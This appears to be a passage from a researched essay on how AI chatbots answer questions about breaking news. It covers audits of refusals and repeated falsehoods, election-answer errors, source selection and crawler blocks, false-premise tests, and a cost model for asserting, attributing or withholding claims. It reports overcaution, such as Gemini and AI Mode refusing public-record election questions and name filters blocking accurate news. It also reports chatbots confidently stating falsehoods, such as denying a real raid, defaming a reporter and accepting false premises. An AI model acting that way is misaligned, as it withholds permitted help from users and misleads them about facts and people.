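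Searches about recent events can also get past the restriction. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran 30 searches about false stories that foreign governments had spread over the previous eight months. Google showed an Overview for 27 of the searches, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A question such as "why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" concerns a recent event, but it may not look like a search for the latest news.

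Apple's summaries condensed several notifications from one app into a line or two, shown under that app's name. In December 2024 the BBC complained that one summary had falsely attributed to it the news that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple first promised clearer labels. It then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, in a test version of its software on 16 January 2025 and for everyone later that month, so users saw publishers' own alerts instead. The summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, but users had to turn them on and were warned that summarising could change a headline's meaning.

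When Apple suspended the software that rewrote headlines, iPhone users lost very little, because the original headlines were already on their phones. But people whose questions Gemini refused to answer in 2024 had to start again elsewhere.

### What happened when chatbots stopped refusing

The best-known figures on refusals come from NewsGuard, which also supplies data to AI companies for their safeguards and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Its monthly audit takes ten circulating false claims and puts each to the major chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wants to spread the claim. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, refusals and other non-answers fell from 31% of responses to zero, while responses repeating the false claim rose from 18%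 to 35%. The remaining responses debunked the claim. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the figures for the month before the second audit.

| Audit | Gave no answer | Repeated the false claim | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls the change a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gained live web search and stopped declining questions, but began to repeat claims from unreliable sites. This explanation is plausible, but the figures do not prove it.

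The comparison is hard to interpret mainly because several things changed at once. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that companies both gave their chatbots web access and had them answer more prompts, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The models and the false claims were also different after a year. New web access cannot explain why Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero to 46% (Dataconomy, 2025), because its product had searched the web from the start.

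In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of prompts and repeated the false claim in response to 18% of all prompts, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt with the same accuracy, the overall rate would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual rise. The prompts they used to refuse may have been harder, but for the end of refusals to explain the whole rise, 55% of the new answers would have had to be false.

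The July figures fit NewsGuard's account less well. Between July and August 2025, false claims rose by 15 percentage points while non-answers fell by only five. Even if every prompt that went unanswered in July had produced a false claim in August, that would explain only a third of the increase. Each audit tested only ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the result substantially.

Differences between products also suggest that a chatbot can answer every prompt and keep its error rate fairly low. According to TechBriefly (2025), every chatbot answered every prompt in August 2025, but Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 17%, compared with 40% for both ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot and 57% for Inflection's Pi.

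Whether the chatbots got worse that year also depends on what one counts. NewsGuard (2025) announced in the subtitle of its press release that the average fail rate had doubled. Under the company's broader definition of failure, which includes refusals, the rate had fallen from 49% to 35%. Debunks rose by 14 points and falsehoods by 17, which is an improvement only if a false answer does less harm than a correct one does good. A cautious gatekeeper would say the harm is greater. But in the same comparison made a month earlier, debunks rose by 24 points and falsehoods by two, which most people would consider an improvement.

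Chatbots have kept answering since then. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, they refused to answer only 0.5% of news questions. In the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Unlike the earlier audits, that test left out requests from people who want to spread a claim, so the results are not directly comparable.

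### The case for withholding

Withholding an answer makes most sense when a mistake is hard to undo and a better source exists or soon will. Voting rules meet both conditions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten US states. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 12% were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter could need. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong.

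Some of these errors could keep a person's vote from being counted. Arizona lets voters fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot within five calendar days of the election, but every model except Gemini gave an older rule of five business days. In 2026, a voter who relied on that would have thought the deadline was 10 November when it was 8 November. The models' answers also tended to omit that such rules had recently changed or depended on circumstances.

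Error rates on election questions vary widely between tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no errors when it tested two AI tools in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, though CyberScoop adds that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues mostly tested models through developer interfaces, without the safeguards of the consumer apps, and before ChatGPT's Democracy Works data went live. Their figures are therefore better evidence for redirecting users to a maintained source than for refusing to answer. Even a redirect can fail, since they also found that election offices needed to clear outdated pages from their own websites.

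In the first hours of a crisis, there may be no better source yet, but there probably will be soon. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributed the high rate at which chatbots repeated falsehoods that month to a surge of breaking news, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. The failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Two months of data are weak evidence for a general pattern, but the drop is what one would expect if fact-checkers need time to publish anything a chatbot could find.

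Waiting works less well for an assistant than it did for Mr. Gates, who could print the story in the next day's paper. An assistant that says "too early to tell" usually depends on the user to ask again. People near an explosion also need some facts immediately, such as which roads are closed, so refusing to discuss the event at all could be dangerous.

The case for refusing to answer may be strongest for accusations against named people, because the person harmed is not in the conversation and may never learn what the assistant said. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. A company can respond by filtering the name. Late that year, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had once falsely said went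 to prison for bribery. The filter prevented it from repeating the falsehood, but also blocked accurate news about him and anyone else with the same name. It would have been better to withhold only the unsupported accusation and still discuss the person.

### What withholding costs

Broad filters block many questions that have safe and useful answers. Gemini would not discuss the attempt on Trump's life, one of the most widely reported events of 2024, because he was a candidate. On the night before the 2020 problem became widely known, AI Mode also declined to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election, although it was public record that she was not up until 2028.

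People who get no answer from a chatbot will look elsewhere, and a search engine may be a worse source, at least for foreign propaganda in English. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, even though NPR had set an easy standard for the search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood, so a user could still be misled by clicking on the wrong link on a page that passed.

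The same test gives some support to Google's restriction on AI Overviews, because the summaries above search results failed more often than the results themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. After NPR shared the searches on which Bing had failed, Microsoft's AI summaries no longer appeared for them. That was a sensible response because users still had the list of links below. Withholding an answer would be less sensible for a chatbot, because its users would have no such list to turn to.

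Deciding which subjects to avoid is also a political choice, even when nobody intends it as one. AI Mode named the winners of the elections Trump won but not the winner in 2020, which looked like a concession to Trump, who says that election was rigged. Gemini's rule in 2024 looked more even-handed, since it covered all election results worldwide. But refusing to say who won in 2020 can still suggest that the result is in doubt, which helps the side that disputes it. If companies avoid subjects because people argue about them, a politician can get an established fact removed from an assistant's answers by disputing it loudly enough.

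OpenAI and Anthropic now count some refusals against a model when they test it for political bias. Bernard doubts that refusing is itself a sign of bias, and a model that declined equally often on both sides would indeed favour neither in that respect. The harder problem is that a subject such as "elections and political figures" never stops being sensitive, so there is no obvious time to lift a filter on it. A rule about evidence would stop blocking an answer once the evidence was sufficient. Under such a rule, an assistant could decline to name the winner of a race on midterm night until the AP had called it, and still say at any time that Biden won in 2020.

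## Choosing which sources to use

If an assistant has to base its answers on evidence, those answers depend on what evidence it finds. On election night the AP can supply it, but for most news the assistant has to choose from search results. Users can see almost none of the factors that determine which sources it uses. These sources depend on whether the assistant searches at all, which pages the search engine has indexed, and how the engine ranks them. They also depend on which publishers have blocked AI companies or signed deals with them, the language of the question, and the kinds of source the model learned to prefer in training.

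### When a chatbot does not search

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it, and said sensational claims about a capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. *Wired* said such answers were expected because the models' training data ended long before the raid.

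*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), a Tow Center for Digital Journalism article in Columbia Journalism Review, rejects that explanation. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. Two queries are weak evidence of inconsistency, and more information was available by 5 January. But OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search when a question needs it, so the article has good reason to call the failure a product defect.

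Searching is slow and expensive, so companies use software to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how that software works. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged a question as "likely fraud" and had therefore spent less computing power on it. A system that spends less computing power on questions that seem implausible could give its worst answers about the most surprising news.

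ChatGPT also made a judgment when it said "That didn't happen," and it had no source for it. An assistant that only relayed reports, and had no recent ones, would have had to say so.

### What a search can reach

A search engine can return only the pages that it or a supplier has collected. Some developers buy access to pages from brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which crawl the web. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that Parallel says more than 100,000 developers use it. If a broker overlooks a local paper, every product that relies only on that broker will miss it too.

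Publishers can also bar AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, by using a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the news rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites barring one had been 23% in September 2023.

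Blocking AI crawlers probably adds less misinformation to chatbots' answers than the figures suggest. Some of the blocked crawlers collect text for training, and a site can block those while admitting the ones that supply live search. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,000 citations from March to May 2025. High-quality outlets received 96.2% of the citations to news outlets by OpenAI's models, 92.2% by Google's and 89.7% by Perplexity's. However, news outlets received only 9% of all citations. Another 10% went to social media, where a website's rating is a poor guide to the quality of an individual post.

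Blocking may have more effect on which reputable outlets users see. The BBC bars AI crawlers and has threatened Perplexity with legal action. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew most on the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent for news. According to *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed*, the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's responses, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, Britain's most trusted news source. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that the Telegraph appeared in 4% and the Sun in 1%. OpenAI replied that it respects the choice of publishers like the BBC to withhold their content.

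Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC widely in the same research despite the block. A robots.txt file is only a request, and the major AI crawlers generally comply, but not all do. The Decoder reported that Perplexity retrieved articles from National Geographic, which had also blocked it, in an earlier Tow Center test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News*. A company that obeys a block can therefore end up with worse sources than one that ignores it.

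### Two weeks of questions from the BBC

Suzgun and colleagues measured how much these differences in sources affect accuracy. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top stories from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. Each question was about a detail such as a figure, a place or an exact quotation. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, answered the questions with web search on.

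| Model | Correct, all services | Correct, Hindi | Correct, false-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

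These scores are high for news only hours old, but the answer options helped. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without them. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, with the smallest drop for Gemini 3 Pro (11 points) and the largest for GPT-4o mini (22). The models' ranking did not change. Real users don't supply five options, so the lower figure is closer to the accuracy they would get. Their questions are also usually vaguer.

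The test also treats whatever the BBC reported as correct. One question asked for the average audience of the TV series *Dawson's Creek*, which the BBC put at about six million. Grok 4 found the figures for each season on Wikipedia, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose five million, which was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that a careful model could reasonably refine a rounded figure, and say that such cases have a limited effect on the totals.

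Hindi was every model's worst language. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they often failed to find the Hindi reporting and answered from English pages on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language shipping sites put the share at 10 to 12%, and models gave those figures instead.

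Answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, though it received only 3.1% of the citations because they were spread over a great many sites. Part of the models' weaker performance in Hindi may also come from the test itself. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. BBC Hindi also runs more local stories, which are harder for models in any language. When the researchers compared questions on the same topic, such as education, the gap shrank but didn't disappear.

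Three AI models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, with a majority vote deciding most cases. In 38.8% the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a related source with different details. It misread the correct source in only 3.3%. Better search could therefore prevent many errors. But not all the errors in the first two groups come from the search engine, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results.

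Different models also relied on different news outlets. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude never. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so most of the facts were available elsewhere. Grok may have had access to the BBC partly because of how it collects pages. Suzgun and colleagues cite a report by the security firm DataDome that one request for Grok to open a page led to 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, and that none of the visits were identified as coming from Grok.

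The researchers list further limits. They had no human readers answer the same questions, so nobody knows how a person with a search engine would have scored. The BBC is prominent on the web, which probably made the test easier than one based on small outlets, but its crawler blocks may have made some answers harder to find. The test also lasted only two weeks, and all of these companies have since released newer models.

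### Questions with a false premise

On four of those days, Suzgun and colleagues also asked questions that contained a small falsehood. For example, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation had given. The options included 53% and "Insufficient information to answer".

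The four models tested answered 88 to 96% of normal questions correctly on those days. With the false premises, their accuracy fell to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Guessing would have given about 17%.

Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Claude noticed 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok noticed fewer and scored much higher. With only four models tested, this pattern could be due to chance. Noticing may matter more to a reader, because a chatbot that points out a mistake in the question gives a useful warning even if it then picks the wrong option.

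Suzgun and colleagues think the models accept the user's version of events and then look for material that fits it. If so, the wording of the question affects the choice of sources before the model has read anything. An assistant could reduce the risk by first searching for the event without the detail the user may have got wrong.

These results probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the questions to deceive. They also asked each model only 100 questions, all in English. Some of the falsehoods were fairly harmless, such as crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation. But asking who attacked a port when nobody did is the same kind of mistake, and the consequences are much worse if the assistant goes along with it.

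### Which outlets users get to see

Accurate answers can still come from a narrow range of outlets. For a week in May 2025, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. They compared the results with those from Google News for the same topics.

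Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News was small enough to be due to chance.

To measure how evenly each system spread its links among outlets, the researchers used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

> G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of outlets) ÷ (2 × n² × x̄)

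Here n is the number of outlets, xᵢ is how many times outlet i appears, x̄ is the average number of appearances, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. Suppose a chatbot gives twelve links to four outlets. If each outlet gets three links, all the differences are zero, so G is zero. If one outlet gets nine links and the others get one each, the sum is 48, x̄ is 3, and G is 48 ÷ 96 = 0.5. The index does not measure how many outlets there are, so a chatbot that gave six links each to two outlets would also score zero. By this measure, only GPT-4o mini was significantly more unequal than Google News.

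Yang found that news citations were even more concentrated in OpenAI's models in the spring of 2025, when Reuters and the AP together received 35% of them. This isn't necessarily bad, since many papers print the agencies' copy anyway, but it leaves less room for local reporters, who may have information that the agencies lack.

Minici and colleagues measured political leaning on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), and controlled for topic and for an article's position in the results. GPT-4o mini and Claude showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News, while Gemini leaned slightly further left. This seems to contradict Yang, who found that left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of news citations, depending on the company, and right-leaning outlets at most 1.2%.

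Both can be right, because they compare the models with different things. Yang rated outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter, so outlets that both parties share equally fall in the middle of the scale. Minici and colleagues used Google News as their baseline, and several earlier studies found that Google favoured left-leaning sources. A model can be to the right of Google News and to the left of the American public, and neither comparison shows where a neutral assistant would be.

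How reliable an outlet appears also depends on who rates it. Media Bias/Fact Check scores outlets from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, and Claude's outlets scored slightly lower than those on Google News. When Minici and colleagues used Wikipedia's ratings instead, all three models' outlets were rated more reliable than those on Google News. The two lists don't cover the same outlets, which may explain part of the disagreement. Claude also linked unusually often to government and campaigning organisations, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch, which are hard to rate as news outlets.

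To check whether users' characteristics affected the results, the researchers described the user as rich or poor, young or old, male or female, and left- or right-wing. None of the sixteen combinations changed the overall patterns significantly, so the patterns probably came from the products themselves.

### What licensing deals may change

Many publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their work. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets that have public partnerships with OpenAI and found that GPT-4o mini ranked them higher and gave them a larger share of its results than the other systems did.

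This could mean that OpenAI favours its partners, but there are other explanations. A partner has little reason to block OpenAI's crawler, and OpenAI may have chosen outlets that its model would have ranked highly anyway. The Guardian's owner announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, yet that May all three models showed the Guardian less prominently than Google News did. In IPPR's findings, published in January 2026, the Guardian was ChatGPT's main source of British news. The two studies used different products and questions, so they can't show what the deal changed. A better test would compare an outlet's position shortly before and after a deal.

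Payment terms are changing too. Pachal, who advises media companies on how to appear in AI answers, reports that large licensing deals are slowing down. Some buyers now pay a publisher only when its work contributes to an answer. The network company Cloudflare adopted this model in July 2026, and Google and Microsoft are testing versions of it. Paying per use rewards publishers whose reporting is useful, but it also gives an AI company a reason to choose a free page over a better one that costs money, and the user would have no way of knowing.

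### What models learned to prefer

Even when two articles are equally easy to find, a model may prefer one because of who published it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets to others, and their preferences were similar across the companies that made them.

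The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that groups left, centre and right coverage of the same story. For each event, models chose one of three articles. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted with the names. Models chose articles written from the right more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

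Preferring some outlets can be reasonable, because a reader who can't check a story has good reason to consider the publisher's record. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the models' preferences are desirable, but the models applied them inconsistently. GPT-4.1 nano chose the AP's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its name, but 53% of the time when given its account name on X. All twelve models were small or are now fairly old, so current assistants may behave differently.

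Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed the influence of real outlets' reputations by inventing both the facts and the sources. Each of 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) saw two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to answer A, first without any sources and then with a source named for each table:

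> source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model choosing between two conflicting claims, A and B, gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 0.15. On average, over thousands of such conflicts, the models preferred government sources most, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

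That order is sensible for an election result or a company's address, but less so when the institution is a party to the dispute. After the explosion at the port, such a model might trust the neighbouring defence ministry more than the dock worker, although only the dock worker was there. Schuster and colleagues also found that models often came to favour a less trusted source if it repeated its claim, which is a serious weakness when one viral post can produce thousands of copies. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept most of the original preferences.

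### The case for a neutral conduit

The case for a neutral conduit starts with how many people use assistants. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If one newspaper wrongly dismisses a story, a rival can print it, but a wrong verdict from an assistant that popular could mislead readers all over the world at once. Minici and colleagues quote a line from the antitrust case against the Associated Press, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1945: "right conclusions are more likely to be gathered out of a multitude of tongues". Defenders of the conduit want the assistant to pass on many views without adding its own.

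Attributed statements also tend to stay accurate as the evidence changes. Facebook had to withdraw its rule against calling Covid-19 man-made, but a report of what health bodies had said about the claim would have stayed true. Readers can see from the attribution who is responsible if the statement is wrong, and the person who did the reporting is better placed to correct it than a company that only summarised it.

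There is also a political argument for an assistant not giving verdicts. Governments and owners have reasons to want it to take their side. A company that has promised never to give verdicts has a principled reason to refuse all such requests, while one that gives them every day has to defend each verdict separately.

The usual objection is that an assistant can't avoid selecting sources, and the evidence strongly supports this. Pachal cites research by the marketing company AirOps that found only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved made it into its answers. Using whatever is available on the open web isn't neutral either, because reputable sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Minici and colleagues conclude that these models are "not neutral conduits", and IPPR's *AI's got news for you* describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices".

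This argument defeats the strong form of the position, in which the assistant adds nothing at all. A defender of the weak form can accept the argument and reply that neutrality depends on how the assistant selects sources. The company could publish a rule for choosing sources before a story breaks and apply it to everybody. Some publishers would still be left out, but they could read the rule and complain if the company departed from it, which they could not do if the preference were hidden in a model.

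### Wikipedia's published ratings

Since 2018, English Wikipedia has had a "perennial sources" list that rates outlets its volunteer editors have repeatedly argued about. The ratings include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "no consensus". Editors should normally avoid "deprecated" outlets, and software blocks links to a few sites that people have used for spam or similar abuse. Anyone can start a discussion about an outlet. Editors then argue from examples of its errors and corrections, and one of them sums up the consensus. The list links to these discussions, so readers can see the reasons for a rating.

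An outlet's ratings can differ by subject. Fox News, for example, has separate entries for its politics and science coverage, its talk shows and its other reporting. Even when an outlet is rated well, editors still have to decide whether it is a suitable source for a particular claim.

The ratings have caused bitter disputes. In 2017, before the list existed, editors decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* as a source in most cases, and the paper accused them of trying to stifle the free press. In 2024 they rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Dozens of Jewish organisations protested. Conservatives complain that right-wing outlets get worse ratings, and Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, wants to abolish source blacklists. Editors reply that the ratings reflect the outlets'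 records.

Publishing the rule doesn't settle whether it is fair, because lopsided totals could come from a biased rule or from outlets on one side making more errors. But critics of Wikipedia can read the arguments and point to a case where editors treated two similar outlets differently, while critics of an AI company's ranking have to infer its preferences from experiments like those of Khan and colleagues.

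An AI company that promised to follow published ratings of news sources would still have to choose which ratings to follow, because raters can also disagree about one another. Wikipedia's editors rate Media Bias/Fact Check generally unreliable, partly because it publishes its own ratings without outside review, while many researchers, including Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, rely on it.

### How well a published rule would work

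A company that rates news outlets becomes an authority on them and no longer just passes on what they report. This is a more modest role than ruling on every story. An outlet's record builds up over years, so the company can judge it calmly, before anyone knows whom the judgment will help. The company also makes far fewer judgments and can explain each one properly.

An outlet's record is only a rough guide to whether a particular article is reliable. Wikipedia's editors rate the *New York Post* generally unreliable. An assistant that followed their list strictly would have had to wait 17 months, until other papers authenticated some of the emails, before relying on the *Post*'s reporting about Hunter Biden's laptop. That delay would have been defensible only if the assistant had still told users that the article existed.

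A list also covers only the outlets that somebody has discussed. The perennial sources list belongs to English Wikipedia and mostly rates outlets that its editors read, so applying it to questions in Hindi could worsen the reliance on English sources that Suzgun and colleagues found. It will also be slow to add new sites, including partisan ones that pose as local papers. And a rule can't give an assistant access to a blocked article. An assistant that rates the BBC highly but can't read it should say so when the BBC's reporting is important to the answer.

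A model may also fail to follow the rule. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the instruction not to be biased failed, but a more concrete one worked better. When they told GPT-4.1 nano to prioritize price when choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. This doesn't prove that a detailed rule about news sources would work, because following a stated preference may be easier than ignoring a learned one. A company could instead apply the rule in its search software, before the model sees the results. It could then let outsiders test whether the software follows the rule by swapping the names on articles.

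For the port explosion, a rule based on reliability ratings would put the news agency's report first and exclude the viral post. But a small local outlet would probably have no rating, and if the rule excluded unrated outlets, the answer would leave out the smoke from the warehouse. A better rule would admit an unrated outlet that names its witness and reports from the scene, and would require the assistant to tell the user that nobody else had confirmed the account.

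## Deciding what to state as fact

Telling the user that nobody else has confirmed an account is one way to treat a claim, and an assistant has several others. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its forces had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), they had not. GDI, the Global Disinformation Index, is an organisation that rates websites for their risk of spreading disinformation. An assistant could treat the Volnoye claim in five ways:

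- assert it: Russia has taken Volnoye;
- attribute it: Russia's defence ministry says that its forces have taken Volnoye;
- say that it is disputed or unconfirmed: the ministry says so, but no independent monitor has confirmed it;
- correct it: there is no evidence that Russia has taken Volnoye;
- leave it out, for example by describing the front line without mentioning the village.

GDI asked Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, the same question eight times. The answer changed each time, and the answers included versions of the first four treatments. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

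The attributed version is accurate, but a reader who doesn't follow the war may take it as confirmation. A correction can be wrong, so "There is no evidence that Russia has taken Volnoye" is safer than "Russia has not taken Volnoye". Facebook had to reverse its rule on Covid-19's origins after treating a lack of evidence as proof of falsehood. Leaving the claim out works only for general questions, since a user who asks about Volnoye by name will notice if the answer avoids it.

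### How newsrooms confirm a story

In its *Accuracy* standard, the American public broadcaster PBS generally requires producers to have at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before they include breaking news. Producers should also be able to name the source of each fact and explain why it is reliable. Steve Buttry writes in *Accuracy*, a guide for the Online News Association, that the question reporters most often forget to ask a source is "How do you know that?" Even senior officials can jump to conclusions or repeat what subordinates told them.

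A named official's word is not enough to state a claim as fact. In October 2019, when most of the details of one breaking story came from President Trump, NPR (2019) told staff in a memo to keep attributing them to him and to note that NPR had not verified them. Claims from anonymous officials need more checking. The Associated Press normally requires a second source for them, according to Bauder (2022), in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*. Editors can make an exception when the source is in a position to know and the information is detailed enough to leave no doubt.

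A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. In January 2011 NPR wrongly reported that Representative Gabrielle Giffords had died after a gunman shot her in Arizona. It had two government sources, but both were passing on what they had heard. Poynter (2012) reported that NPR later made the mistake the first case study in its ethics handbook. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and err independently, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand, but if two of them are repeating the third, all three will be wrong one time in ten.

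An assistant can do some of these checks quickly. It can compare published accounts, trace each one to its source, read a court filing or official statement instead of an article about it, and look for earlier copies of a video. But an assistant that answers within seconds can't phone the port authority, ask the dock worker where he was standing, or find out who an anonymous official is. It depends on reporters for new evidence, and an article that looks like a second source may just reword the first.

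### What each mistake costs

After these checks, the assistant still has to decide how sure is sure enough. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that a claim is true, and suppose that:

- asserting the claim costs 10 if it is false and nothing if it is true;
- withholding it costs 4 if it is true and nothing if it is false;
- attributing it costs 3 if it is false, because the claim still spreads, and 1 if it is true, because readers remain less sure than they could be.

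The expected losses are then:

> assert: 10(1 − p)
>
> withhold: 4p
>
> attribute: 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. Withholding and attributing have the same expected loss when 4p = 3 − 2p, so p = 0.5. Attributing and asserting have the same expected loss when 3 − 2p = 10(1 − p), so p = 0.875. The assistant should therefore withhold a claim when p is below 0.5, attribute it when p is between 0.5 and 0.875, and assert it when p is above 0.875.

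At three o'clock, an hour after the port explosion, an assistant might estimate the chances like this:

| Claim | p | Loss if asserted | Loss if withheld | Loss if attributed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blast injured eleven people | 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 | Assert |
| A warehouse fire caused it | 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | Attribute |
| The militant group attacked the port | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | Withhold |

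By evening, investigators have confirmed the fire and p for the second claim has risen to, say, 0.98. The expected loss is now 0.2 for asserting the claim and about 1 for attributing it, so the assistant should state it as fact. The assistant can still discuss the viral post without making the accusation. For example, it can say that the video doesn't show where or when it was filmed, which is a different claim with a p close to 1.

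The cut-offs depend entirely on the losses. Call the loss from asserting a falsehood a, from withholding a truth w, from attributing a falsehood f, and from attributing a truth t. As long as the first result below is smaller than the second, the same steps give:

> withhold below f ÷ (w − t + f)
>
> assert above (a − f) ÷ (a − f + t)

| Situation | a | w | f | t | Withhold below | Assert above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
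| The original losses | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| An accusation against a named person | 100 | 4 | 30 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| A warning to leave an area | 10 | 40 | 3 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Readers overlook the attribution | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The assistant should not report an accusation, even with attribution, until it is very likely true. It should relay a warning to leave even when the warning is probably false, because staying could be fatal. The last row shows that attribution is useful only if readers notice it. If f reaches 7.5, the two cut-offs meet at 0.71, and attributing a claim is never the best choice.

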